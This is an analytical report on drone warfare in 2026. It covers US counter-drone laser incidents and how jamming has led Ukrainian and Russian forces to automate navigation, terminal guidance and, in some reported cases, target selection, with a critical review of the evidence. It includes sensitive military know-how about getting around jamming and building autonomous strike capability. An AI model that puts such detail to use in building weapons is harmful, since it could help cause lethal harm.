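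About two weeks later, soldiers near Fort Hancock, 50 miles southeast of El Paso, shot down a "seemingly threatening" drone that belonged to CBP, as Funk and Toropin (2026) report in *US military uses laser to take down CBP drone, lawmakers say*. The FAA closed more airspace, but this did not affect commercial flights. FLYING's *Pentagon Anti-Drone Laser Prompts 2nd Texas Airspace Closure* cites an unnamed Pentagon official who said a preliminary internal report found that CBP had not told the military about its flight. The military therefore treated the drone as unknown.

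The FAA and the Pentagon then tested the laser at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Testers fired it for several seconds at part of a retired Boeing 767 and flew aircraft behind simulated targets to see whether the laser's safety system would stop it from firing. The laser also shut down when it picked up the signal of an unrelated aircraft approaching Albuquerque, miles away. On 10 April the FAA (2026) announced that, with its safety controls, the system does "not pose undue risk to passenger aircraft".

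That finding shows whether the laser is likely to harm an airliner, but it doesn't explain why two agencies on the same border didn't know what the other was doing. The shut-off also may not protect every friendly drone, since the published description emphasises signals from commercial aircraft, which a border patrol drone may not send. The task force declined to release the agreement the two agencies signed. Small Wars Journal's *Integrating Counter-Drone Systems into the National Airspace* (2026) reports that the agreement allows approval in advance under set conditions, so the FAA should need fewer emergency closures.

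In a letter about the Texas incidents, Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate the coordination failures. In June, Representative Gabe Vasquez of New Mexico was still asking for an official report on the El Paso closure (Lopez, 2026, *US Rep. Gabe Vasquez seeks report on what caused El Paso airport closure*).

A shared flight plan could have prevented the Fort Hancock mistake, because CBP knew where its drone was and the soldiers didn't. It could not have identified the balloon, which had no operator to file a plan, so the crew needed better sensors or more time to look. By September the laser was back in use. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75%* reports that, according to military officials, it had taken down 11 drones in less than two weeks. The officials linked this to a 75 per cent fall in drone activity, but two weeks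 is too short to tell a lasting effect from a temporary lull.

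## Why does jamming move decisions from the operator to the drone?

A shared flight plan can keep a friendly jammer from cutting a drone's control link, but it doesn't stop enemy jammers. Ukrainian and Russian engineers have responded by moving parts of the operator's work into software on the drone, which keeps running when the link fails. So far they have mostly automated the flying. In most published accounts a person still chooses the target, although some newer software makes it hard to say where the person's choice ends.

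### Six steps of a strike

The table divides a strike by a radio-controlled drone into six steps.

| Step | What the operator does | What a lost link breaks | What software can do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off | Launches the drone | Little, because the pilot's antenna is close | Launch a group one after another |
| Navigation | Follows landmarks on the video or a satellite position | The drone crashes, hovers, lands or turns back | Hold a course, or compare the ground with stored maps |
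| Search | Watches the video for targets | Nobody sees the picture | Mark likely targets |
| Choice of target | Decides what to attack | Nobody can choose, so the mission normally ends | Suggest a target, or in some reported cases choose it |
| Final approach | Steers by the video | The drone misses or crashes | Steer towards a target the pilot has marked |
| Attack | Flies into the target or drops a munition | The pilot can't drop the munition or call off the strike | Finish the strike on the marked target |

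The link tends to get worse as the mission goes on. By the last two steps, the drone is furthest from its pilot and closest to any jammer protecting the target. It is also flying low, so a hill or building can block the signal even without jamming.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company that makes guidance modules, left automatic take-off and landing until the last of five stages in its plan for full autonomy, perhaps because a pilot's radio link is easiest to maintain at take-off. The plan appears in CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study that draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and Ukrainian and American manufacturers.

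### Navigation without satellites

Drones don't carry equipment for detecting jammers, so the pilot learns of jamming when the link weakens, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Штучний інтелект та "автопілот"* (2026). The simplest software response works like cruise control. The pilot switches it on as the signal worsens, and the drone keeps its height, speed and direction until it has crossed the jammed area. This works best when the area is narrow. A crosswind that pushes the drone sideways at 5 metres a second will put it 300 metres off course in a minute if nothing corrects for it.

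On longer flights, the drone has to work out where it is. Before take-off, the crew loads satellite pictures of the route. In flight, the onboard computer compares the camera's view of the ground with these pictures and takes the best match as the drone's position. Between matches, it can estimate the drone's movement from how the ground shifts from one video frame to the next, a method called visual odometry.

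The drone's estimate of its position gets worse with distance. If the error is 2 per cent of the distance flown, the estimate is off by 200 metres after 10 kilometres and by 20 kilometres after 1,000. Each new match with a stored picture corrects the error.

Ukraine's long-range drones need to navigate by themselves because they have to cross a strip of Russian jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border, according to CSIS. The crossing takes 20 minutes at 180 kilometres an hour. A typical route also has more than 1,000 waypoints to avoid air defences, so a drone that doesn't know its position could fly into them. When CSIS examined the Liutyi, the drone flew parts of the route by itself, but an operator still handled most of the final approach. Officials declined to explain how the operator stayed in contact with it.

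Russia uses the same method on its Molniya, V2U and Lancet drones, and specialists recently found it on the Geran-4 and Geran-5. Serhiy Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's president, described these findings in 24 Kanal's *Дрони, які не бояться РЕБ* (2026). He said that Google's images of the ground are good enough for basic orientation, and that a drone correcting its route by images alone is completely immune to electronic warfare.

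Jamming can probably disrupt navigation by camera. RBC-Ukraine reports that Ukrainian jammers disorient Russian cruise missiles by interfering with their radio altimeters and optical navigation. Snow can also make the terrain look unlike the stored pictures. Drones from the American company Skydio could at first navigate by camera only below 30 metres, because the camera couldn't pick out enough features from higher up. Skydio later raised the limit to 300 metres.

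If such a drone flies without any link, friendly jammer and gun crews have only the route entered in Mission Control to go by.

### Finding a target and choosing it

Ukraine's Avengers software searches drone video for Russian equipment and works with DELTA. The Defence Ministry said in 2025 that Avengers could identify about 70 per cent of enemy equipment in video streams, taking 2.2 seconds per object, according to UNITED24 Media's *What Can Ukraine’s Battlefield AI Do?*. The ministry counts more than 50,000 video streams a month from unmanned systems along the front, so even an imperfect search saves a lot of work. But Avengers searches video that has reached the network, so if jamming cuts the video link, the drone needs recognition software on board.

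CSIS reports that the distance at which onboard software recognises targets rose from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in the best conditions.

Soldiers disagree about how well the software works. In Radio Svoboda's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* (2026), a Ukrainian soldier says it can detect a target a kilometre away that the pilot may not see at all. But an officer in the Unmanned Systems Forces said in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* that AI-assisted drones in battlefield tests regularly missed targets that sharp-eyed pilots found. The officer spoke in April 2026, six months before the soldier, and the software may have improved since then. They may also have been talking about different drones and targets.

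The software is weakest when a target looks different from its training images. After Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's drone attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, Russian crews repainted their aircraft and put tyres on them to make them harder for the software to recognise.

Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, told Euromaidan Press that the company's model identifies Russian targets with more than 80 per cent certainty. In his demonstration, this certainty was a percentage shown on screen above each vehicle. Such a percentage normally measures how closely the image matches what the software has learned, not how often the software is right, so a model can mistake a decoy for a real target with a score of 90 per cent.

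Ukraine says a person must make any decision to strike, according to *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Pavlov and Hunder, 2025). One practical reason, according to RBC-Ukraine, is that the software could mistake a civilian or a civilian vehicle for a target. In June 2025, ISW's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* found that drones with machine-learning functions still needed an operator for tasks such as identifying the target.

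If the link fails before the operator has chosen, the drone should give up its mission. Engineers can avoid this by having the operator choose earlier, while the link still works, or by letting the software choose. Most have had the operator choose earlier. But soldiers from Ukraine's Khartiia brigade said in March 2026 that their Bumblebee drones can work with or without a pilot, including under jamming, according to LB.ua's *«Спинити розвиток уже неможливо»* (2026).

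### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance is the usual way to let the pilot choose a target before the link fails. The pilot flies to the area, finds a target on the video and marks it. In The Fourth Law's version, the pilot flips a switch and a red square appears around the target. One program then follows the target from frame to frame while another flies the drone towards it. If the link still works, some systems let the pilot make small corrections.

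Letting software steer the drone is useful because many portable jammers reach no further than 300 metres. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour crosses that distance in about 11 seconds, so the software has to steer for only that long.

Terminal guidance also helps when video is delayed. Interviewees told CSIS that the signal could lag by two to three seconds. A truck driving at 60 kilometres an hour moves 33 to 50 metres in that time, so a pilot who steers towards its position on the screen will miss. Delays this long probably occur on connections with relays or several processing stages, since ordinary FPV video arrives in a fraction of a second.

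Bombers also need an automatic release function, because they have to drop a munition and return. The Fourth Law was testing this in a laboratory in early 2025. The pilot would take back control after the release and fly the drone home.

The further away the pilot can mark a target, the less clear it becomes whether the pilot or the software chose it. A Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex told Pavlov and Hunder about a strike at 20 kilometres on what appeared to be a Russian tank, and said it would have been impossible without the software. He said he could place a mark 2 to 3 kilometres from a car and the software would adjust to the car, because its developers had trained it on cars and motorcycles.

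At that distance, a pilot may see little detail. A car 4.5 metres long is about two pixels long when seen from 2.5 kilometres by a camera with 1,280 pixels across a 60-degree view. At 500 metres it is about 11 pixels long. A zoom lens shows more detail, but if two vehicles are close to the pilot's mark, the software may in effect choose between them.

A longer approach also leaves more time for the situation to change. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone takes 90 seconds to fly 2.5 kilometres. If the link fails at the start, nobody can call off the strike if the target vehicle drives into a village or its passengers get out to surrender. It is less reasonable to say that a human is in the loop when the software steers for 90 seconds than when it steers for 11.

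### How much does the software help?

The best-known figures come from CSIS, which reports that autonomous navigation raised the success rate of drone strikes from about 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. CSIS uses "autonomous navigation" broadly, and the figures seem to depend mostly on terminal guidance. It also reports that crews can often achieve their aim with one or two drones instead of the eight or nine they needed before.

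These claims are roughly consistent. A crew needs about eight drones on average for one success at a success rate of 12 per cent, and 1.3 at 75 per cent. To be at least 90 per cent sure of a hit, it would need 15 drones at a success rate of 15 per cent, but only two at 75 per cent.

According to the study's summary, strikes became "three to four times" more likely to succeed, but this fits only the top of the starting range. A success rate of 70 to 80 per cent is three and a half to four times a starting rate of 20 per cent, but seven to eight times a starting rate of 10 per cent.

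The starting range is a problem because operators elsewhere in the study say that most missions with small, cheap FPVs succeed 10 to 15 per cent of the time, while highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50 per cent. For a pilot who already succeeds half the time, a rate of 70 per cent is a relative improvement of only 40 per cent.

The Fourth Law's module cost $50 to $100. If an FPV costs $500 and the module adds $100, the cost of one success falls from about $3,300 to $800 when a new pilot's success rate rises from 15 to 75 per cent. For the skilled pilot who goes from 50 to 70 per cent, it falls only from $1,000 to about $860. An army with many new pilots therefore gains much more from the module than one with a few excellent ones.

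All these rates come from interviews, not trials. CSIS says several people from military organisations and companies agreed on them, which makes them more credible than one company's claim, but some of those companies sell the software. The study also doesn't define success precisely, and it notes that drones were likely to hit a tank somewhere but not necessarily at its weakest point.

The estimates rested on limited experience. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-assisted drones in 2024, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million drones it built that year. If the best units received them first, or used them on easier targets, the comparison would overstate the software's benefit. A fair trial would randomly assign the same crews drones with and without the software, then count every launch.

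Other sources give a smaller improvement. Kirichenko (2025) puts hit rates at 30 to 50 per cent without AI and around 80 per cent with it. An unnamed Ukrainian official gave Reuters the same lower range for manually controlled drones in 2024, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. The official said hit rates had fallen to that level, so the range applies to pilots who were already under heavy jamming.

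In 2026, a Russian Telegram channel that analyses Ukrainian drones gave the Hornet, a fixed-wing strike drone, a success rate above 80 per cent, according to Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys*. The channel has little reason to praise a Ukrainian drone, but it may want to alarm Russian commanders, and it can't easily know how many Hornets crashed on the way.

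There is better evidence that the technology has spread. *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere* (Axe, 2026) reports that AI targeting reached short-range FPVs on a large scale in 2025 and mid-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. Since spring 2026, the mid-range drones have repeatedly struck Russian supply convoys in a zone extending about 240 kilometres behind the front. This is a clear advance on the capability described in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s AI drones have 18 months to outpace Russia*, which said the drones could not hit moving trucks.

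Pilots still matter. *Teaching Humans in the Loop* (Matlack and Gill, 2026) cites an estimate that the pilot's skill, experience and adaptability determine up to 80 per cent of a mission's success. The general point is sound, though it is hard to see how anyone could measure that share. CSIS reports that soldiers can learn the automatic functions in 30 minutes to a day. Someone with half an hour's training can mark a target, but may not be able to find one or tell it from a decoy.

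### Cables that keep the pilot connected

Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming without handing any of the pilot's decisions to software. They are the main alternative to terminal guidance at short range, and their share of the drones used by Ukraine's National Guard rose from about a fifth to 70 per cent, according to Vivdych. Russia has made the same change in some areas. In Gwara Media's *Russians expand area for using fiber optic drones in Kharkiv Oblast* (2026), a drone operator in Ukraine's Forpost brigade says 90 per cent of the drones Russia uses for attacks in the brigade's combat area are fibre-optic. He also says Russian cables have lengthened from 20 or 30 kilometres in 2025 to 50.

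Ukraine has struggled to get enough fibre-optic FPVs. Denys Shmyhal, the former defence minister, said the armed forces had received 352,000 since July 2025, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Drone shortages and severed links* (2026). In the same article, Ihor Raikov, who heads the drone service of the Khartiia brigade, said the state directly supplied at most about a third of units' demand. If that held across the army, units wanted around 175,000 a month. Some of the rest came from volunteers or through e-points.

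Deliveries then rose quickly. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine has delivered 92% of last year’s fiber-optic drone total* (2026) cites the Defence Ministry as saying that its procurement agency supplied 374,000 fiber-optic drones in 2025 and more than 92 per cent of that number again by April 2026. This is at least 86,000 a month, nearly three times the 2025 average but still only about half of the estimated demand. Sharp rises in component prices have also put contracts at risk.

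Soldiers complain about more than the cable's weight and snagging. In CEPA's *A New and More Deadly Drone on Russia's Battlefields*, one calls the drones expensive and says his unit uses them only for assaults, while another says they take too long to prepare. The pilot also has to stay within a cable's length of the target, which is within reach of enemy drones. Russia's Rubicon drone centre has made killing Ukrainian drone operators a priority, according to Euromaidan Press.

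A cable also doesn't reduce the number of pilots an army needs, because one person still has to fly each drone from launch to impact.

### Pilots far from the front

Remote operation lets some Ukrainian pilots stay in control of their drones and out of danger. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said in April 2026 that operators in Kyiv, Lviv or abroad could fly interceptor drones near the front, and that they had shot down targets from hundreds and thousands of kilometres away. Pakhnyuk (2026) reported in *Ukraine first to scale remotely operated interceptor drones, defense minister says* that more than ten manufacturers had added the function.

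The Ukrainian manufacturer Wild Hornets set the record distance, just over 2,000 kilometres, in a demonstration. The demonstration shows that the connection can work at that range, but not how often it works during an attack. Fedorov gave no success rate for remote pilots.

A signal takes only about a hundredth of a second to travel through 2,000 kilometres of cable, but network equipment and video processing add more delay. An interceptor flying at 300 kilometres an hour covers 17 metres in a fifth of a second, which can be enough to miss a small drone, so remote pilots may benefit from terminal guidance too.

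The last part of the connection is harder to protect. Even if the pilot is safe in Lviv, the interceptor needs a radio link to a nearby station, and an opponent can jam that link. Jamming is a smaller problem for interceptors than for strike drones because interceptors usually fly over their own side's territory. An FPV drone attacking a trench would lose its link near the target, as it does now. A network failure could also leave every remote pilot without a drone to fly.

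Remote control makes better use of pilots. If ten launch sites each need a pilot on duty but attacks reach only three sites at once, three remote pilots could cover all ten, though each would still fly one interceptor at a time.

### Too few operators

Even without jamming, Ukraine would have a strong reason to automate its drones. Its political and military leaders see drones as a possible answer to the army's shortage of soldiers, according to OSW (2025). But if every drone needs its own pilot, the army will be short of pilots instead. Ukrainian developers are therefore automating tasks in reconnaissance, bombing, interception and ground robots so that one operator can run several machines.

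*One pilot, five bombers* (Mukhina, 2026) reports that Lasar's Group, a Ukrainian drone unit, has one pilot run a raid by five bombers. The unit is among Ukraine's five most successful at destroying Russian equipment, and its pilots had destroyed $14 billion worth by April 2026, according to LB.ua (2026). It still has trouble finding people. Its members said they had gone public about six months earlier because they needed recruits and money to grow, but potential recruits still tell them they have never heard of the unit.

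Russia is trying something similar. A source in its arms industry told the state news agency TASS that operators had combat-tested software that let them switch between several FPV drones while the others cruised on their own. According to ISW, the source also claimed that AI would shorten training by one to two months.

The Ukrainian Defence Ministry's multi-drone control, which the Da Vinci Wolves use for cargo, works in much the same way. All the drones appear in one interface, and the operator switches between them with a click. The ministry describes the drones as invulnerable to electronic warfare because they fly without GPS, but it also says that they keep their bearings "thanks to secure communications". They still seem to depend on a link that an opponent could attack.

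The number of drones one person can handle depends mainly on how long each needs manual control:

maximum drones per operator = flight time ÷ minutes of manual control

If a 30-minute flight needs 3 minutes of manual control, one operator can control at most ten drones, and only if those minutes never overlap. With ten drones, the operator would have no time to rest or deal with a fault.

Five drones would keep the same operator busy for half of the flight. But if each drone needs its three minutes at a random moment, there is about a 95 per cent chance that at least two will need the operator at once. With only two drones, the chance is still 21 per cent.

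Staggering the launches helps a lot. If five drones take off six minutes apart, the operator has three minutes free between arrivals. But a drone that arrives four minutes late will need the operator at the same time as the one behind it. A cargo drone can hover and wait, though this uses some battery, while a bomber waiting near its target may not survive.

Having one pilot fly five bombers also saves fewer people than the ratio suggests, because someone still has to load the munitions and change the batteries. If each bomber has a crew of four, including one pilot, five bombers need 20 people. Replacing the five pilots with one reduces that to 16.

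To raise the ratio much further, an army has to shorten the manual part of each flight. If the operator only has to approve a target, and does so in 30 seconds, the maximum for a 30-minute flight rises from 10 drones to 60. The operator would then have to judge a new target every 30 seconds without a break. Skif, the Ai-Petri developer, said air-defence operators begin to lose concentration after 15 to 20 minutes. In that time, this operator would have approved or rejected 30 to 40 strikes.

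## Have machines already decided to kill, and when might they replace operators?

An operator can't judge a new target every 30 seconds for long. The most radical solution is to let drones attack without an operator's approval, and the Russian and Ukrainian armies have probably both tried this. In July 2026, a Russian drone that apparently picked its own aiming point killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city near the front. A Ukrainian drone maker says autonomous drones killed Russian soldiers two years earlier, but nobody else has confirmed his account. As of early December 2026, there is no good evidence that either army has replaced its operators on a large scale.

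### Ten quadcopters in "Terminator mode"

New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) made the older case public on 10 June. Its source is Oleksandr Kokhanovskyy, a games entrepreneur who co-owns the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians by choosing their own*, he described ten quadcopters that flew 3 to 5 kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to "Terminator mode", in which an AI model searched for targets by itself.

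Nobody could watch or stop the drones after that. "There is no connection to the drone at all," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He said his company had not repeated the trial.

Accounts of the test differ on its result and on whose drones it used. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports two Russian soldiers killed, while dev.ua reports several soldiers and a truck. AVBrief says the drones were Kokhanovskyy's, but dev.ua says only that the Ukrainian military ran the test.

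Some accounts put the test near Bakhmut and others near Chasiv Yar, while dev.ua names both. The towns are only about 10 kilometres apart, so a flight of several kilometres could fit either description.

Most accounts date the test to 2024. InternetUA also says it took place "about two years ago", but places it during a Ukrainian counteroffensive. That fits the summer of 2023 better, since by mid-2024 Russia was attacking around Chasiv Yar. The article also garbles the town's name, apparently through machine translation, so its mention of a counteroffensive deserves little weight.

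A bigger problem is that there was no video to confirm that the drones had killed people. InternetUA says that, according to the developers, destroyed equipment and dead Russian soldiers were found in the area afterwards. But this was one of the most heavily shelled parts of the front, and artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have killed the soldiers. It is also unclear what, if anything, most of the ten drones hit.

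*Line Crossed?* says that a manufacturer has "confirmed" the killings, which is too strong a word for one man's account of an event two years earlier. Mako's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (Small Wars Journal, 2026) is more careful. It traces the claim to Kokhanovskyy and notes that the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it and probably never will. Kokhanovskyy wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous weapons and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, so he benefits if people believe the technology works.

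The claim is still plausible. According to dev.ua, New Scientist reported in 2023 that Ukrainian drones were finding and attacking vehicles without human help. Software that can recognize a truck can usually be trained to recognize a person. Kokhanovskyy also says the project stalled because of Ukraine's restrictions, which would explain why nobody has seen a second test.

Those restrictions are unclear. Mako writes that Ukraine prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. That can't be literally true, because many Ukrainian drones already use terminal guidance. Dev.ua gives a narrower, more believable version, in which the ban covers the final stage of attacks on enemy soldiers.

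### What did people decide in 2024?

If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, people chose the area, the time and the number of drones, and launched them knowing the drones would attack whatever they found. The software chose which person or vehicle to attack, and when. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, craigssmith describes the human decision as "anything the machine identifies inside this box may be attacked."

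So people decided to kill, but they didn't choose whom. The crew of a Harpy makes a similar decision when it sends the drone to search for radar signals. But a Harpy looks for a military transmitter, while these drones looked for people, and a camera can't easily tell a soldier from anyone else.

The value of the human decision depended on what the crew knew about the area. A drone that takes ten minutes to arrive starts its search with information at least ten minutes old. In that time, a person walking at 5 kilometres an hour covers more than 800 metres, enough to cross most of a search area one kilometre wide. Near Bakhmut, where almost all civilians had left, the crew could reasonably assume that anyone moving on the Russian side was a soldier. The same assumption would be reckless over an inhabited town.

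### Libya in 2020 and Crimea in 2026

The first such attack may have happened earlier, in Libya in 2020, when forces allied with the government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of Khalifa Haftar, a rival commander. A United Nations panel of experts wrote in March 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons, including the Kargu-2, had hunted down the convoys. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that carries an explosive charge. According to the panel, its programming let it attack without a data link to an operator.

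The UN panel did not identify anyone killed by a Kargu-2, or show that software had chosen the target in any strike. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the drone can't attack unless an operator presses a button. Both the panel's and STM's statements could be true if the drone had an autonomous mode that nobody used in Libya. The panel is a better source than Kokhanovskyy because it wasn't selling drones, but only he describes a specific attack.

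The account of the Crimean case comes from Mykhailo Fedorov, who was Ukraine's defence minister for six months until President Zelenskyy dismissed him in July 2026. He gave the original interview to The New York Times on 30 July, and the newspaper published it the next day as *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026). Fedorov described a drone that chooses its targets with no radio connection to a pilot. He said Ukraine had tested it in strikes in Russian-occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it.

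This is stronger evidence than the 2024 account, because Fedorov had run the ministry until a few weeks earlier and was describing recent strikes. But he is an enthusiast, and he named the weapon's maker as an example of the kind of company he might join. He also didn't say whether the drone was looking for radars, vehicles or people, or how large an area it searched, which are the most important details for judging the case. No deaths from the Crimean tests are publicly known.

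### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the best-documented case, Russian drones attacked a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, and one of them killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48. Ukrainian investigators concluded that this drone, a cheap fixed-wing model called the Molniya, had chosen its final target by itself. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the evidence, which The New York Times published in August.

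The group of about six drones had cameras but no antennas, and none was transmitting. This is good evidence that nobody was flying them by radio. It doesn't show that they could choose a target, because a drone that flies to stored coordinates doesn't need an antenna either.

Inside the drone, investigators found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a minicomputer powerful enough to recognise objects in video. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that it costs a few hundred dollars and that buyers can get it through resale markets, although Nvidia doesn't sell it in Russia. The computer's unencrypted data included pictures of the terrain, which the drone could use to stay on course, and code that the Ukrainian experts said showed which kinds of targets the drone had been trained to recognise and attack.

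That code is the most important evidence because it alone points directly to target selection. The only source for it is experts from one side of the war. New York Times reporters saw and photographed the computers in two similar drones, but the article did not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three civilians.

There is good reason to be cautious about the label "AI" with this drone in particular. In October 2025, StateWatch's *"Molniya" with AI* described the Molniya's supposed artificial intelligence as a video tracker with a marketing name. A tracker follows something a person has already marked. The Jetson computers and the target code suggest that Russian engineers had gone well beyond a tracker by the following summer. Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May.

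Even if the investigators are right, the software's choice was small. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) says operators had directed the drone towards a specific target, and the software then had to find something to hit there, such as a propane tank. If the station was 50 metres across, that choice could have moved the explosion by at most a few dozen metres.

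The drone may not have hit the target its software selected, either. According to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), it crashed into a wall on its way to the station, and the debris killed the three people. The headline of El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* (2026) describes the drone as completely guided by AI, which is probably true of the last part of the flight, but that doesn't mean the software selected the three civilians as targets. The deaths resulted mainly from Russian operators' decision to attack a petrol station in a city.

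The case therefore has the best evidence, though the software had one of the narrowest choices. The evidence for the 2024 test, in which the software had a very wide choice, is very weak.

Ukraine announced its first confirmed shootdown of an AI-equipped Molniya a few days after the attack, according to Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s AI drone can’t be jammed or detected* (2026). The drone transmits nothing, so radio detectors can't pick it up and crews have to find it by other means, such as radar, microphones or their own eyes.

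In March 2026 there were claims that Russia had struck central Kyiv with an autonomous version of its Lancet drone, but Ukrainian officials denied that the drone was a Lancet, Kyiv Post reported.

### Drones over Kyiv in December

By December 2026, concern had shifted to larger drones. Russia increasingly attacks Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets, according to vlasti.net's summary of a Financial Times report from 3 December. That day, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential district, killing at least four people, and another killed one person in an apartment block.

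Serhiy Beskrestnov, the radio specialist, said that when jamming affects such a drone, its standard program makes it keep searching for a target "as long as it has fuel", while a different program makes it strike anywhere. A jet drone flying at 400 kilometres an hour with ten minutes of fuel left can search along a path of more than 60 kilometres.

Jamming can therefore shift part of the decision from people to software during a flight. A planner may have chosen one building before launch. If jamming keeps the drone from reaching it, the software looks for another, which nobody has approved. The planner still accepted that risk by launching a drone with this program at a city.

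It is much less clear that this happened at the shopping centre. The drone could have been following stored coordinates, or a Ukrainian interceptor or jammer could have thrown it off course. Finding out would require examining the wreckage and code, as in Zaporizhzhia.

Ukrainian analyst Ivan Luzghin estimates that Russia sent 60 to 65 jet-powered drones against Kyiv in 48 hours of daylight attacks (cited in Kryzhanivska, 2026, *Ukraine Drone Brief*). He argues that Russia is using the city to calibrate the drones' AI guidance and judging the results from videos that residents post. That would explain why Russia attacked in daylight, which helps cameras but also helps the defenders. But this is an inference, and Russia could have other reasons, such as frightening people at work.

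Kryzhanivska also writes that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. She draws on a study by the Ukrainian research group Molfar Intelligence Institute and the technology news site AIN. According to the study, Russian weapons already navigate without satellites, lock on to targets and continue after losing their link. But for weapons that search for and choose their own targets, it cites reports from Ukrainian intelligence.

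According to the same study, full autonomy is a single step away, and neither hardware nor software prevents it. A computer the size of a credit card, costing about $100, is enough for navigation and for following a marked target. Recognising and classifying targets requires something like the Jetson. If that is right, the remaining step is a decision by commanders. Outsiders may not notice when they make it, because a drone that needs approval can look identical to one that doesn't.

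### Interceptors and guns that still wait for a click

Most of the autonomous systems that Ukraine advertises still involve a human operator. On 8 June 2026 Fedorov, then defence minister, announced that a new interceptor had shot down a Shahed in a combat trial in the Kharkiv region. InternetUA quotes him as saying that the technology automates 95 per cent of the process, from launch to destroying the target. The operator watches the approaching drones on a screen, selects one and clicks. The interceptor then flies to the Shahed and uses AI to recognise it at close range.

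The 95 per cent is presumably a share of the steps or the time, and the remaining 5 per cent includes the decision to attack. So a person still makes that decision, even if their part takes only a few seconds. Kokhanovskyy's planned 64-drone battery would also leave the last step to a person.

DevDroid, a Ukrainian company, makes remotely controlled machine guns that detect and follow people automatically. It could let them fire automatically too but has chosen not to, according to the BBC's *The new AI arms race changing the war in Ukraine*. Its representative, Vadym, said AI might not be able to tell a Ukrainian soldier from a Russian one because they may wear the same uniform. He wants more experience and feedback from ground forces before enabling the feature. The same problem arises with similar drones, except that soldiers don't carry identification tags.

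The table sorts the cases by what people chose and what the weapon attacked.

| Case | What people chose | Person's role in the final choice | Target | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kargu-2, Libya, 2020 | Unclear | Disputed | Retreating convoys | UN panel; manufacturer disagrees |
| Ukrainian drones, reported in 2023 | Unclear | Reportedly none | Vehicles | Press reports |
| "Terminator" test, 2024 | Area and time | Reportedly none | People and a truck | One drone maker |
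| Strikes in Crimea, 2026 | Unclear | Reportedly none | Unclear | Former defence minister |
| Molniya, Zaporizhzhia, July 2026 | A petrol station | Probably none | Probably fuel tanks; three people died | Wreckage and code, examined by Ukraine |
| Jet-powered drones, Kyiv, December 2026 | Probably a first target | Possibly none after jamming | Buildings | Officials and analysts |
| Ukrainian interceptor, June 2026 | Each target | Selects and clicks | Drones | Defence minister, with video |
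| DevDroid machine gun | Each target | Fires remotely | People | Manufacturer |

In this war, autonomy is routine only for searching video, navigating without satellites and steering towards a target that a person has marked. Both sides are testing drones that choose their own targets, and Russia is testing them on inhabited cities. The most ambitious versions have only been announced, such as a drone that would find a target, bomb it, check the damage and fly home after a soldier presses a button on a phone.

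### How have the forecasts done?

In July 2025 Fedorov, then Ukraine's digital minister, acknowledged that fully autonomous drones might still be years away and would need a lot of research and investment, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. About a year later, he was describing the tests in Crimea. If he meant a working drone, he was too cautious, though his estimate may still prove right for drones in routine use. His nearer goal was to let operators control drones at the front from any city in the country, which Ukraine had achieved for some interceptors by April 2026.

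Yaroslav Azhnyuk, the head of The Fourth Law, told the BBC in late 2025 that thousands of weapons that find and destroy targets by themselves, including interceptors, could be in place by the end of 2026. Yuriy Myronenko, Ukraine's deputy defence minister, said at the time that such a system did not exist yet, although Ukraine had "partly implemented it in some devices".

Azhnyuk's forecast has less than a month left, and there is no public sign of thousands of Ukrainian drones that choose their own targets. The interceptor that Fedorov presented in June comes close, and he said that production was already expanding. The forecast could prove roughly right if "autonomous" means that the drone does everything after one click, but it almost certainly won't by Azhnyuk's own description, in which the drone also finds the target.

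Some interceptors still depend heavily on communications. In November, SpaceX's restrictions on Starshield, its satellite service for government and military users, disrupted Ukrainian crews hunting Shaheds. Kryzhanivska writes that after three days, all missions that used the service had reportedly failed. This shows that these crews were far from being able to launch a drone and let it finish the mission alone. It is only indirect evidence about autonomy, though, because an interceptor that picks its own target may still need a link to receive radar data on where to look.

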